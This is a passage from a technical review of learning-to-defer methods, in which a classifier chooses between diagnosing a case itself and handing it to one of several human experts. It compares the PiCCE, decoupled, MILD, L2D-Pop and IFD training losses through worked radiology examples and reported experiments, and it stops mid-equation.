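If nobody was right, the second term is zero. On the pneumonia film, B is the only correct doctor, so the loss stays near 2.61 whichever doctor has the slightly higher score. If both doctors had been right, the loss would switch from one doctor's term to the other's when their scores were equal, but it would not jump because the terms would be equal too. Liu and colleagues proved that the loss is continuous whenever the underlying loss is continuous and treats all experts alike, as softmax and one-vs-all do.

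PiCCE also limits the dilution. The top-ranked expert earns a reward whenever she is right. The second earns one only when the first is wrong and she is right, and so on down the list. At most one expert earns a reward on each case, so the probabilities of earning one add up to the chance that at least one expert is right, which cannot exceed 1. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the divisor is almost exactly 2. The top diagnosis gets a share of 0.45 and the top-ranked expert 0.40, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.011. The second-ranked expert gets only 0.08, although she is just as accurate, so a department cannot use PiCCE's scores to judge how accurate its other doctors are.

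With perfect training, PiCCE is guaranteed to give the most likely diagnosis the highest score among the diagnoses. The guarantee that it also chooses the right expert requires that one expert be strictly the best on the case, and that adding her to any group of the others raise the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding anyone else would. Liu and colleagues call this condition mild and note that PiCCE may work without it. The condition holds, for instance, when the best expert is at least as good as the others on every class and strictly better on one, and the experts' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed.

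It can fail when weaker experts are right on each other's mistakes, because the loss may then favour one of them over the most accurate expert. Suppose that, on a hundred films the software cannot tell apart, doctor B is right on 80 and doctors C and D on 75 each, but C and D are never wrong on the same film. Of B's 20 mistakes, only C is right on 10 and only D is right on the other 10. If the system ranks B first, the rewards go to B on 80 films, C on 10 and D on 10. If it ranks C first and D second, they go to C on 75 films and D on 25. The experts' part of the average loss can fall to 1.33 with the first ranking and 1.26 with the second, so perfect training would rank C or D first and give B no weight.

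In the dog-expert test, PiCCE prevented accuracy from declining as experts were added. The error of its softmax form went from 42.1% with 4 experts to 41.3% with 20, and the error of its one-vs-all form stayed between 42% and 43%. Liu and colleagues also used MiceBone, a set of 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres, each labelled by the same eight professional annotators. As the number of annotators rose from two to eight, the softmax error rose from 15.2% to 16.7%, while PiCCE's fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. PiCCE also left less work for people. With eight annotators, its classifier handled 61% of the images itself, compared with 44% under softmax.

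The results were weaker on Chaoyang, a collection of colon tissue images with two real pathologists and up to six simulated ones. The error of PiCCE's softmax form still rose, from 1.2% with two experts to 2.0% with eight, though plain softmax's error rose more, from 1.3% to 3.4%. The tables compare PiCCE only with the two older losses, so they don't show whether it beats a classifier with no experts.

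Rewarding one expert lowers the others' scores, a problem that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* calls starvation. Suppose a generalist and a specialist both read a film correctly, and their current shares are 0.30 and 0.20. PiCCE picks the generalist, whose slope is $2\times0.30-1=-0.40$, so her score rises. The specialist's slope is $2\times0.20=0.40$, so her score falls, although she was right. On the next such film, the generalist has a larger lead, so PiCCE picks her again. A small lead early in training can therefore become permanent, and the specialist may receive no cases even where she is the better choice. PiCCE's guarantee does not rule this out, because it concerns the lowest point of the loss, which training may never reach.

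### Separating the classifier from the experts

The alternative in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* is to stop making diagnoses and doctors share one total. Its *decoupled loss* uses a softmax for the classes alone and a separate yes-or-no predictor for each expert. Write $p_y$ for the probability given to the true label, $u_j$ for the predicted chance that expert $j$ is right, and $t_j$ for 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. The loss is

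$$\Phi_{\text{dec}}=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the experts' total weight in training, and dividing by $J$ splits it evenly among them. For the pneumonia film, with $\lambda=J=2$, the classifier's term is 0.41, because pneumonia now has probability 0.67 among the three diagnoses. Doctor A, who was wrong, adds 1.31 and doctor B adds 0.31, so the total is 2.03.

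The slope for each expert's score is $\frac{\lambda}{J}(u_j-t_j)$, which is 0.73 for A and −0.27 for B. Training therefore raises the score of B, who was right, and lowers the score of A, who was wrong. Adding ten more doctors would not change either slope as long as $\lambda/J$ stayed the same, and training never lowers one correct expert's score in favor of another's. With perfect training, every $p$ and $u$ equals the true chance of being right, so the system can compare the highest diagnosis probability directly with the highest expert probability.

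The error bound has the form

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;\max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\ \sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\,\sqrt{\text{excess loss}}$$

where each excess is the distance from the best achievable value. If $\lambda/J$ is at least a quarter, the multiplier is $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, with any number of experts. The equivalent multiplier for the softmax loss is $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$, which is about 6.5 with twenty experts. To keep the smaller figure, a department has to raise $\lambda$ as it adds doctors. If it leaves $\lambda$ at 1, the multiplier grows from 2.83 with four doctors to 6.3 with twenty.

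The decoupled loss's guarantee is loose even though its multiplier is fixed. Because the bound includes a square root, a loss within 0.01 of its minimum ensures only that the error is within 28 percentage points of the best. The 2025 loss of Mao and colleagues has a multiplier of $K+J$ but no square root, so with three diagnoses and twenty doctors, a loss within 0.01 of its minimum ensures an error within 23 points of the best. The two losses are on different scales, but the comparison shows that the bound alone is a weak reason to prefer the decoupled loss.

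The experiments provide stronger evidence. In one simulation, 24 experts had nested skills, so that whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were right too. The best expert was right 99% of the time on the cases that suited experts, and the other 23 added nothing. The training set had only 900 cases in 16 classes. The system trained with the decoupled loss made 0.02 more mistakes per hundred cases than the best possible rule, compared with 23.8 more for PiCCE and 34.8 more for softmax. In another simulation, which included a rare specialist, the system trained with the decoupled loss chose the specialist in 99.4% of the cases where she and a competing expert were both right, while the system trained with PiCCE never chose her.

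The team built each simulation to expose a particular weakness in a rival loss, so the size of these gaps says little about ordinary use. A test on CIFAR-10 with a real image network and redundant simulated experts gave smaller ones. The figures are system accuracy:

| Training method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
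| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

PiCCE's accuracy did not fall as experts joined, which supports the claim that it stops the dilution. But it was about five points less accurate than a classifier with no experts. PiCCE's own classifier was right 88% to 90% of the time, so the system lost accuracy by deferring. Only the decoupled loss beat the classifier with no experts at every pool size, by about one point.

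The decoupled system was again the most accurate with 5, 10 and 20 real annotators from CIFAR-10H. With ten annotators, the classifier was right on 89.2% of images under the decoupled loss, 89.0% under PiCCE and 88.8% under softmax. Under one-vs-all it averaged 79.9% and varied widely between groups of annotators, and under the 2025 loss of Mao and colleagues it was right on 7.7%. The team had frozen a pretrained network and trained only the part on top of it, but this did not keep every classifier accurate.

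On the forest-cover task, with five trained models as experts, the classifier trained with the decoupled loss was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 92.9% for one trained without experts. The full system, which could defer to the experts, was right only 93.4% of the time, so deferring seems to have lowered accuracy.

### When one expert is usually the best choice

A deferral system can also fail to send a specialist the cases she handles best because the training data contain few examples of them. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, use the term *expert imbalance* for data in which the same expert is the best choice on a large majority of cases. A rule that always picks that expert is then right most of the time, and training may never improve on it. Medical classifiers have the same difficulty with rare diseases, and the usual corrections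 rebalance the labels. Those corrections may not fix expert imbalance, because one doctor can be the best choice for most films even when the labels are balanced.

Cortes and colleagues designed their method, MILD, for two-stage training. It gives each option $k$ its own margin $\rho_k$. If $r_k$ is the option's score and $w_k$ is a weight that is larger when the option costs less, the loss on one case is

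$$\sum_k w_k\,\log\sum_{k'}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{k'}-r_k}{\rho_k}\right)$$

The theory suggests setting each margin roughly in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases in which that option is best. An expert who is best on 95% of cases then gets a margin about 2.7 times that of an expert who is best on 5%, for example 0.8 and 0.3. With these margins, when the expert who should win a case trails by one point, her loss term before weighting is 1.50 if she is the common expert and 3.37 if she is the rare one. The larger penalty for overlooking the rare expert makes up for how seldom she is the right choice.

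Cortes and colleagues state an error bound with a multiplier of $\sqrt2$ for any positive margins, but a case with two doctors seems to contradict it when the margins differ. Suppose the common doctor is right on 90% of films of a certain kind and the rare specialist on 60%, and the loss weights each doctor by that accuracy. With margins of 0.8 for the common doctor and 0.3 for the specialist, the average loss is 1.17 when the common doctor's score is higher by 0.2 and 0.99 when the specialist's is. Minimising the loss would send these films to the specialist, who is less accurate on them. Unequal margins can evidently overcorrect, so a department should check them on held-out cases and not rely on the bound.

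The main test used three language models from the Qwen 2.5 family as experts on exam questions in mathematics and history. Based on errors alone, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of questions. An earlier two-stage loss sent it 99.6% of questions, while MILD sent it 83.3%. MILD lowered the error rate only from 43.8% to 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across runs, so this test shows better use of the small models but no clear gain in accuracy.

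The benefit was clearer when the larger models cost more to use. The best allocation would have sent 31.2% of questions to the largest model. The earlier loss sent every question to the cheapest model, while MILD sent 17.9% to the largest. MILD lowered the combined cost of errors and computing from 0.928 to 0.813. With equal margins, the new loss reached 0.884, so more than half of the improvement came from using different margins.

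### Comparing the explanations and the remedies

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss's target, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* also attributes it to how training steps add up, and Cortes and colleagues point to a shortage of examples. The first two explanations fit the softmax loss well, but neither fully explains the worst result in the dog-expert test, a 21-point rise in error with one-vs-all. One-vs-all does not divide its scores by the sum of the experts' accuracies, and the gradient for each score does not depend on how many other experts were right.

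Accuracy likely falls because the classifier and the expert predictors usually share most of the network. With twenty experts, the tasks of predicting them can then affect what the shared part learns more than the single classification task does. The decoupled loss does not remove this risk. Raising $\lambda$ with the number of experts would preserve the error bound but let the experts' total influence grow. A small fixed $\lambda$ would limit that influence but weaken the bound.

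The remedies have been only partly compared with one another. The decoupled loss beat PiCCE in the simulations and the CIFAR-10 tests, but its designers ran all of these tests and did not repeat the dog-expert or MiceBone tests, in which PiCCE did well. Cortes and colleagues compared MILD with the earlier two-stage loss and three general-purpose losses, but not with PiCCE or the decoupled loss. All of their experts were simulated or trained models, so MILD has not been tested with human experts.

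To find out which problem it has, a department can train a classifier alone and compare it with the one in the full system on the same films. If the one in the full system is less accurate, the experts are probably causing it to underfit, although lower accuracy can also be an intended result of leaving cases to experts who handle them well. Two-stage training prevents this underfitting because the second stage cannot change the classifier. If the classifier is sound but a specialist receives almost none of the films she reads best, the problem is the deferral rule. In that case, the decoupled loss is the better-tested choice for joint training, and MILD is worth trying if the classifier is already fixed.

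## Deferring to a new expert from a few examples of their work

A network trained with the losses described so far has no score for a doctor who was not in the training data. Fitting one would require her answers on many old films, and a doctor covering one shift would not have time to read them. In 2024, Tailor and colleagues introduced learning to defer to a population (L2D-Pop), which replaces the separate scores with a single deferral score that depends on a description of the doctor on duty. It can score a new doctor if the department has a few dozen examples of her work.

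### Experts as draws from a population

The method assumes that the doctors in the training data and any it might later defer to all come from one fixed distribution, the *expert population*. The argument for this is that radiologists who might work at the same hospital have presumably had similar training and certification, so patterns learned from some of them should hold for the rest. The population can contain many kinds of specialist, but the training data must include enough doctors to show what kinds there are.

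Write $e$ for the expert on duty and $m_e$ for her answer. The deferral rule becomes $r(x,e)$, with both the case and the expert as inputs, and the system's error is now an average over experts as well as cases. The best rule defers exactly when

$$P(m_e=y\mid x,e)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

Only the left side changes when the doctor changes.

To train such a rule, the network produces one score $g_k$ for each diagnosis and one deferral score $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$, where $\psi_e$ is a list of numbers describing expert $e$. In the softmax version, each expert who answered a training case adds

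$$\Phi_e=-\log\frac{e^{g_y}}{Z_e}-\mathbb{I}[m_e=y]\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp(x,\psi_e)}}{Z_e},\qquad Z_e=e^{g_\perp(x,\psi_e)}+\sum_{k}e^{g_k}$$

The pneumonia film from earlier has diagnosis scores of 1, 2 and 0 and a deferral score of 1 for either doctor. It adds 0.63 to the training loss for doctor A, who was wrong, and 2.25 for doctor B, who was right. The next training step lowers the deferral score for A's description and raises it for B's.

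Each expert has her own total $Z_e$, which avoids the dilution described in the previous section. If $p_e$ is the expert's chance of being right, perfect training gives deferral a share of $p_e/(1+p_e)$. The divisor never exceeds 2, however many experts are in the training data. (The paper's appendix prints a minus sign in this divisor, but its equations lead to a plus.) Tailor and colleagues proved that both this loss and a one-vs-all version are consistent.

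Their rule applies to one available doctor at a time, but a department with three doctors present can use it to choose among them by computing the deferral score for each and picking the doctor with the highest. The diagnosis scores are the same whoever is on duty, so after perfect training that doctor is the one most likely to be right. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, chose among simulated experts in much this way.

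### What the average expert hides

A department could also ignore who is on duty and model the average member of the population. This needs only one deferral score, with no description attached:

$$\Phi_{\text{avg}}=-\log q_y-\Big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbb{I}[m_e=y]\Big)\log q_\perp$$

Here $q_y$ and $q_\perp$ are the softmax probabilities of the true label and of deferral, and $E$ is the number of experts who answered. If seven of ten doctors read an X-ray correctly, the deferral term has a weight of 0.7. Tailor and colleagues use this method as their main baseline because it should match L2D-Pop when all the experts are alike.

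On the film from the first section, doctor A is right 60% of the time, doctor B 90%, and the classifier 70%. If the doctors are on duty equally often, their average accuracy is 75%, so a rule based on this average always defers, and the department is right 75% of the time. A rule that accounts for which doctor is on duty uses the classifier on A's shifts and defers on B's, so the department is right 80% of the time.

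Tailor and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating points in three clusters. Two clusters each contained a single class, and the third was an even mixture of two classes, so no classifier could do better than guess there. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time on every kind of point. The average-expert baseline deferred on the same region whichever expert was available. That region was too large for the worst expert, who did far worse than guessing, and too small for the best, who would have been right on nearly all of the mixed cluster. L2D-Pop, given 60 examples of each expert's answers, never deferred to the worst expert and sent the whole mixed cluster to the best.

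Only one of the baseline's mistakes, deferring to the worst expert, follows from averaging. If the three experts are equally common, their average accuracy on the mixed cluster is about 59%, which is better than guessing, so a perfectly trained average rule would defer the whole cluster to whichever expert is present. That would be right for the best expert, so the baseline's failure to defer to that expert must come from imperfect training. The perfect average rule would still defer to the worst expert, and it would be right 59% of the time on the mixed cluster, compared with 75% for a rule that adapts to the expert.

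Deferral also cannot make use of the worst expert's consistent errors. With only two classes, if someone is wrong 99% of the time, the opposite of her answer is nearly always right, but a deferral system has to accept her answer as it stands. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) instead gives the person's answer and the image to a model that makes the final decision. This model could in principle learn to reverse such an answer, but the method requires a person to look at every case.

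### Turning past answers into a description

The description $\psi_e$ could be a list of facts about the doctor, such as her years in practice, her certificates and the quality of her past diagnoses. But someone has to know which facts matter, and two doctors with the same career can have different weaknesses. L2D-Pop can instead use a *context set*, which is a small number of cases with their true labels and this doctor's answers. Tailor and colleagues suggest that she could create it by reading some old films as a warm-up before her shift.

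The simplest way to use the set is fine-tuning. The department first trains the average-expert system, then continues training it for a few steps on the new doctor's cases. The experiments used between 1 and 20 steps and changed only the final layers of the classifier and the deferral rule. Too few steps leave the system close to the average, and too many make it overfit the fifty cases. Fine-tuning also makes the classifier's own answers vary slightly from doctor to doctor, although the best classifier does not depend on who is on duty.

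The alternative is an encoder, a small network $\gamma$ that turns each past case into a list of 128 numbers. Its inputs are the image's features, the true label and the doctor's answer. The description is the average over the $B$ cases in the set:

$$\psi_e=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b)$$

The order of the cases makes no difference, and the set can be any size. During training, the system draws context sets for the training experts and adjusts $\gamma$ together with the deferral rule, so the 128 numbers come to encode information that helps predict when an expert will be right. The system then needs no further training for a new doctor. It encodes her cases once and reuses the result all night.

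Averaging gives every past case the same weight, even if only a few resemble the film that has just arrived. Attention replaces the equal weights with weights $w_b(x)$ that add up to one and are larger for past cases similar to the new one:

$$\psi_e(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_b(x)\,\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b)$$

Suppose a context set has ten films. The doctor correctly read the two that look like the new film, but only four of the other eight. Her unweighted accuracy is 60%. If attention gives the two similar films a weight of 0.4 each and the others 0.025 each, her weighted accuracy is 90%. The real encoder averages lists of numbers rather than right-or-wrong marks, so even an unweighted average can hold separate information about each class. Attention should help most when the doctor's strengths depend on differences that the class labels do not record.

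In the paper's timings, one pass over 5,000 images took about 15 seconds with an encoder and 248 seconds with fine-tuning. The test changed the expert after every eight images, so fine-tuning ran 625 times, at about 0.4 seconds each. A department that changes doctors once a shift would not notice that delay. However, each round of training took almost four times as long with the encoder.

Tailor and colleagues also tried MAML, a meta-learning method that trains a model to fine-tune well. For each training expert, it copies the deferral rule, fine-tunes the copy for a few steps on that expert's context set and measures how well the copy does. It then adjusts the shared starting point so that the fine-tuned copies do better. MAML worked poorly at first because the network's batch normalisation rescales signals using statistics from a group of images, while the tests presented images one at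 a time. Another kind of normalisation solved this but made the classifier less accurate. With this change, MAML was better than plain fine-tuning at choosing cases for the experts, but its gains in system accuracy came largely from a better classifier. Training was also unstable on one data set. Tailor and colleagues found it hard to balance the classifier against the deferral rule and used plain fine-tuning in the main comparison.

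### The 2024 experiments

The main tests used CIFAR-10, HAM10000 (skin-lesion images in seven classes) and a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. The context sets held 140 cases for HAM10000 and 50 for each of the others. Tailor and colleagues simulated ten experts for training, replaced five of them with new ones for the test, and drew one expert at random for each test image. The experts were the specialists from the first section, each always right on one class, or on five classes for traffic signs. If $p$ is the probability that an expert knows the answer on any other class, a CIFAR-10 expert is right on 27% of all images when $p=0.1$ and 96% when $p=0.95$.

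With the most specialised experts, L2D-Pop was more accurate than the average-expert baseline on all three data sets, because the experts were right more often on the cases it sent them. The encoder gained more than fine-tuning did. The advantage shrank as $p$ rose and the experts became more alike. When a cap limited the share of deferred cases, fine-tuning did at least as well as the baseline across the range of $p$. The encoder did so on traffic signs and HAM10000 only when the experts were highly specialised.

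In two of these tests, many of the new experts probably behaved exactly like an expert in the training data. Each expert was perfect on one class, so only ten different experts were possible on CIFAR-10 and seven on HAM10000. If the simulation drew each expert's class independently, about 65% of the new experts on CIFAR-10 and 79% on HAM10000 would have duplicated a training expert. The traffic-sign test was stricter, because there are more than 960,000 ways to choose an expert's five signs from the 43.

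Simulated specialists are also easy to recognise. Fifty CIFAR-10 images include about five from each class. At $p=0.1$, an expert gets all five right if the class is her speciality, and about once in 4,000 tries if it is not. Real doctors' accuracy varies less. A doctor who is right on 60% of a certain kind of film will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time, and would then be hard to tell from a colleague who is right on 90%.

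A separate test checked whether attention finds strengths that the labels don't show. It merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups of five, and the classifier had to predict only the group. Each expert specialized in four groups, and within each she was always right on three of the five original classes. The 100 cases in her context set were labeled only by group, so the encoder had to work out from the images which classes within a group she knew. Attention beat plain averaging and beat fine-tuning by a wider margin. Using attention added only about a tenth to training time.

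### Later measurements

Strong and colleagues compared L2D-Pop with an average-style baseline on HAM10000 and three other medical data sets, using the same kind of simulated expert. The figures below are for experts whose specialities had appeared in training. Each cell gives L2D-Pop first and the baseline second, as system accuracy averaged over every possible share of deferred cases, from none to all:

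| Data set | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 74%, 65% | 80%, 77% | 89%, 88% |
| Blood cells | 82%, 67% | 86%, 78% | 93%, 90% |
| Retinal scans | 70%, 65% | 75%, 73% | 81%, 81% |
| Liver tumours | 84%, 66% | 82%, 78% | 91%, 91% |

Describing experts individually adds 5 to 18 points when they are specialised and 0 to 3 when their skills mostly overlap. A hospital whose radiologists are all good at the same things would gain little from it.

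In the same comparison, a system with a separate score for each expert did about as badly as the average-style baseline when tested on the experts it had trained with. At $p=0.2$ it scored 64% on HAM10000, ten points below L2D-Pop. This is puzzling because such a system should learn which expert specialises in what. The baselines may therefore be weaker than they could be, and the table may somewhat overstate the gains.

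*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* compared all the versions with five experts seen in training and five new ones, each described by 50 cases. Every expert knew about 80% of the classes and was always wrong on the rest. The systems trained mostly on generated expert answers, and the classifier was deliberately small. These are the system accuracies with the smallest sets of real answers that the paper reports in detail, about 100 per expert:

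| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76.3% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| Average expert | 85.8% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.8% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Encoder, plain average | 89.1% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Encoder, attention | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement over the classifier came from having strong experts, since even the average-expert system gained 9.5 points on CIFAR-10. Using information about the individual expert added about 3 more points, but only with an encoder. Attention made no difference, which is consistent with the idea that it helps mainly with strengths that can't be seen from the labels.

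The same paper varied the experts' strength on CIFAR-10. When the experts knew five of the ten classes, the encoders scored 4 to 5 points above the classifier alone, while fine-tuning and the average-expert system scored about 4 points below it. When the experts knew only two classes, every method scored below the classifier, the plain encoder by 0.9 points, the encoder with attention by 3.6, and the other two by about 12. A department with weak or very narrow experts should therefore check that deferring helps before it adopts any of these methods.

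A new doctor has to give only a few dozen answers, but training the system takes far more. The L2D-Pop loss allows different experts to answer different cases. In the 2024 experiments, however, all ten experts answered every training case, which takes no human effort when the experts are simulated. Pitawela and colleagues and Strong and colleagues both say the method requires every expert to answer every training case. On the blood-cell data, with 11,959 training images and four experts, that would mean 47,836 answers, compared with 480 for the four context sets.

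All these results depend on the population assumption. Strong and colleagues found that L2D-Pop's accuracy falls when new experts have specialities that no expert seen in training had. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a later ICLR 2026 paper, attributes such failures to encoders that tie skill to particular classes.

### When there are no past answers

Some doctors will arrive without a context set. A fine-tuned system can handle them because, without any new training steps, it remains the average-expert system. An encoder has no such fallback, because it was always trained with a context set, so its training doesn't determine what it does with an empty one. Tailor and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the expert's description with zeros, and the classifier kept nearly 99% of the cases. They consider this appropriate, since not deferring is a safe choice when the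 system has no information about the expert.

Whether it is safe to refuse to defer to an unknown expert depends on how good the experts are, and the paper is unclear about that. It describes the test as using the most diverse experts and gives $p$ as 0.95, but in its main experiments 0.95 is the setting where experts are most alike. If $p$ was 0.1, the unknown expert was right on only 27% of images, and not deferring was the better choice. If it was 0.95, she was right on 96%, probably more than the classifier, and the system lost useful help by not deferring. In the example with doctors A and B, refusing to defer to an unknown doctor gives 70% accuracy, and treating her as average gives 75%. A department whose doctors are usually good would do better with the paper's other suggestion, which is to keep a second system that models the average expert and switch to it when the context set is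 missing.

### Choosing the warm-up cases

Tailor and colleagues advise making the context set representative, recent and as large as possible without burdening the expert. These aims conflict. If a doctor takes two minutes to read a film, fifty films take an hour and forty minutes, which few doctors could spare before a shift.

A random sample is representative on average but can miss rare cases. If a condition appears in 2% of films, more than a third of random sets of fifty will contain no example. In the traffic-sign test, with 50 cases for 43 classes, about 13 signs would be missing from a typical set even if all were equally common. Pitawela and colleagues avoid such gaps by having each new user label the same number of images from every class, 200 in all for CIFAR-10. Their system then matches the user to one of several profiles, which it learned by grouping real annotators who made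 similar mistakes. Twenty cases per class give a much more precise estimate of accuracy than five. The doctor who is right on 60% of a kind of film would get at least 16 out of 20 right only about 5% of the time.

L2D-Pop could also use balanced sets, but its encoder should then train on them as well. Otherwise it may misestimate a doctor's skill only because the mix of cases differs from the mix in training. The same problem arises if the department saves time by reusing films the system has already deferred to her, since those tend to be the hard ones.

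Even a perfect sample of a doctor's work shows only how accurate she was at the time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A sample taken in the early morning would therefore overstate such a group's specificity later that morning. Mou and colleagues also analyzed CIFAR-10H and found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. This is weaker evidence, because only nine of 2,571 workers showed such a drop and some of those drops may be due to chance.

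L2D-Pop was designed to handle a switch from one expert to another, but it treats each expert's skill as fixed. A second context set at midday would correct its description of the doctor, but would require the doctor to read another fifty films. The department could instead add the morning's cases to the original context set as their true labels came in, but many diagnoses are not confirmed until days later, after the doctor's shift has ended.

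## New experts who differ from those seen in training

L2D-Pop assumes that new experts come from the same population as those seen in training. A hospital would break this assumption if it trained the system on doctors who were all weak at reading tumours, then hired one who was good at it. L2D-Pop's accuracy drops with such newcomers. To prevent this, Strong and colleagues proposed a deferral rule that cannot distinguish between diagnoses. They released it in February 2025 as Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer (EA-L2D) and revised the paper in May. The paper's third version, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, renames the method IFD, explains the failure differently and reports new experiments.

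### How an encoder learns the wrong lesson

L2D-Pop's encoder takes in labels and experts' answers in fixed positions. If there are ten diagnoses, it might represent the third diagnosis as a list of ten numbers, with a one in third place and zeros elsewhere. Each position has its own weights in the network. According to *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, this lets the network learn shortcuts such as "defer if the doctor is strong in position 3", which work only while specialists are strong in the same positions as in training.

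Suppose none of the doctors in the training data could recognize diagnosis 7. Their descriptions all looked alike in the entry for that diagnosis, so the system never learned to defer when the entry shows a strong doctor. A new doctor then arrives who is right on 95% of films with diagnosis 7, while the classifier is right on 50%. The system should defer to her on these films, but it will probably classify them itself, because that was the right choice with every doctor in its training data.

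A shortcut can also send a newcomer too many films. If every doctor seen in training who was strong on diagnosis 3 was also strong on 4 and 5, position 3 alone was enough to predict skill on all three. A newcomer who is good only at diagnosis 3 may then receive films of diagnoses 4 and 5.

### Why the numbering should not matter

Suppose the hospital renumbers its diagnoses so that pneumonia moves from 3 to 7, and it applies the new numbers to the true labels, the doctors' past answers and the classifier's outputs. The patients and the doctors are the same as before, so every film should go where it went before. The best deferral rule has this property. If $\pi$ is the renumbering, then

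$$P(\pi(m_e)=\pi(y)\mid x,e)=P(m_e=y\mid x,e),\qquad \max_k P(\pi(y)=k\mid x)=\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The doctor's answer still matches the true label on exactly the same films, and the classifier's highest probability has the same value, whatever its position. The decision stays the same because neither side of the comparison changes.

A standard encoder doesn't guarantee this. For example, a toy deferral score might be $2a_3+0.5a_7$, where $a_k$ is the doctor's accuracy on diagnosis $k$. A doctor who is right on 90% of films with diagnosis 3 (pneumonia) and 40% of films with diagnosis 7 scores 2.0. If the hospital swaps the two numbers, the same doctor scores 1.25, and the film might go to someone else. Training could happen to produce weights that treat all positions alike, but nothing in training favors such weights if the numbering in the data never changes.

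When a new expert's strengths differ from those seen in training, some deferral decisions should change, because the films and the classifier are still the same. This makes the case slightly different from renumbering the diagnoses. A symmetric rule still helps, because whatever it learned about sending films of diagnosis 3 to a specialist in diagnosis 3 applies equally to films of diagnosis 7 and a specialist in diagnosis 7.

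The argument depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. A real classifier might be overconfident about tumours and underconfident about pneumonia. A rule that doesn't distinguish between the two conditions can't correct for these errors, though L2D-Pop can in principle.

### Estimating accuracy one diagnosis at a time

IFD replaces the learned description with a count. For each diagnosis $y$, let $n_y$ be the number of films in the context set with that true label and $t_y$ the number the doctor read correctly. Her accuracy on that diagnosis, $\theta_y$, is unknown, so the method represents it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The starting belief, or prior, is $\mathrm{Beta}(a_y,b_y)$, and the films update it to

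$$\theta_y\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a_y+t_y,\;b_y+n_y-t_y)$$

If $A$ and $B$ stand for the two updated numbers, the mean and variance are

$$\mu_y=\frac{A}{A+B},\qquad \sigma_y^2=\frac{AB}{(A+B)^2(A+B+1)}$$

A uniform prior, $a_y=b_y=1$, treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. Some records then give these estimates:

| Films read correctly | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
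|---|---|---|---|
| No films yet | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The Beta estimates rank the doctor with 9 out of 10 correct above the one with 2 out of 2, because two films are weak evidence. Raw percentages would reverse that order. A diagnosis missing from the context set still gets an estimate, a middling accuracy with a wide margin of error.

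The estimates depend only on labels and answers, so the system can compute them once, before the doctor's shift. L2D-Pop also has to encode the images in the context set, and its description gets worse if they are distorted. IFD still outperformed L2D-Pop at every level of added image noise tested.

### What the deferral rule sees

The rule looks up values for only two diagnoses, the classifier's top choice for this film and the one on which the doctor's estimated accuracy is highest. It does not receive the whole list of estimates, because a list in a fixed order would bring back the positions.

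Suppose a doctor read 9 of 10 pneumonias, 2 of 2 tumours and 6 of 10 normal films correctly. For a new film, the classifier gives a probability of 0.50 to tumour, 0.40 to pneumonia and 0.10 to normal. The rule receives six numbers:

| Quantity | Value here |
|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for its top diagnosis (tumour) | 0.50 |
| Classifier's probability for the doctor's best diagnosis (pneumonia) | 0.40 |
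| Doctor's mean accuracy on the classifier's top diagnosis | 0.75 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.038 |
| Doctor's mean accuracy on her best diagnosis | 0.83 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.011 |

A small network turns these into a deferral score, and the film goes to the doctor if that score is at least as high as the highest diagnosis score. The table includes the words "tumour" and "pneumonia" only to help the reader. If the hospital renumbered its diagnoses, the six numbers would stay the same, and so would the decision.

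The drawback is that the rule has no information about the doctor's skill on any other diagnosis. Suppose the classifier gives pneumonia 0.50, tumour 0.40 and normal 0.10, and two doctors are each right on 60% of pneumonias and 95% of normal films. One is right on 90% of tumours and the other on 20%. The first has a 76% chance of reading this film correctly and the second 48%, compared with the classifier's 50%, so only the first should get it. But normal is the best diagnosis for both doctors, so if the estimates of their skill match these accuracies and are equally certain, the rule uses the same six numbers for each.

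### Training with discounted estimates

The training loss needs no answer from the doctor on the training film itself, which greatly reduces the number of expert answers the method requires. It uses her estimated accuracy instead. With $q_y$ and $q_\perp$ as the softmax shares of the true label and of deferral, and $\hat k$ as the doctor's estimated best diagnosis, the loss on one film is

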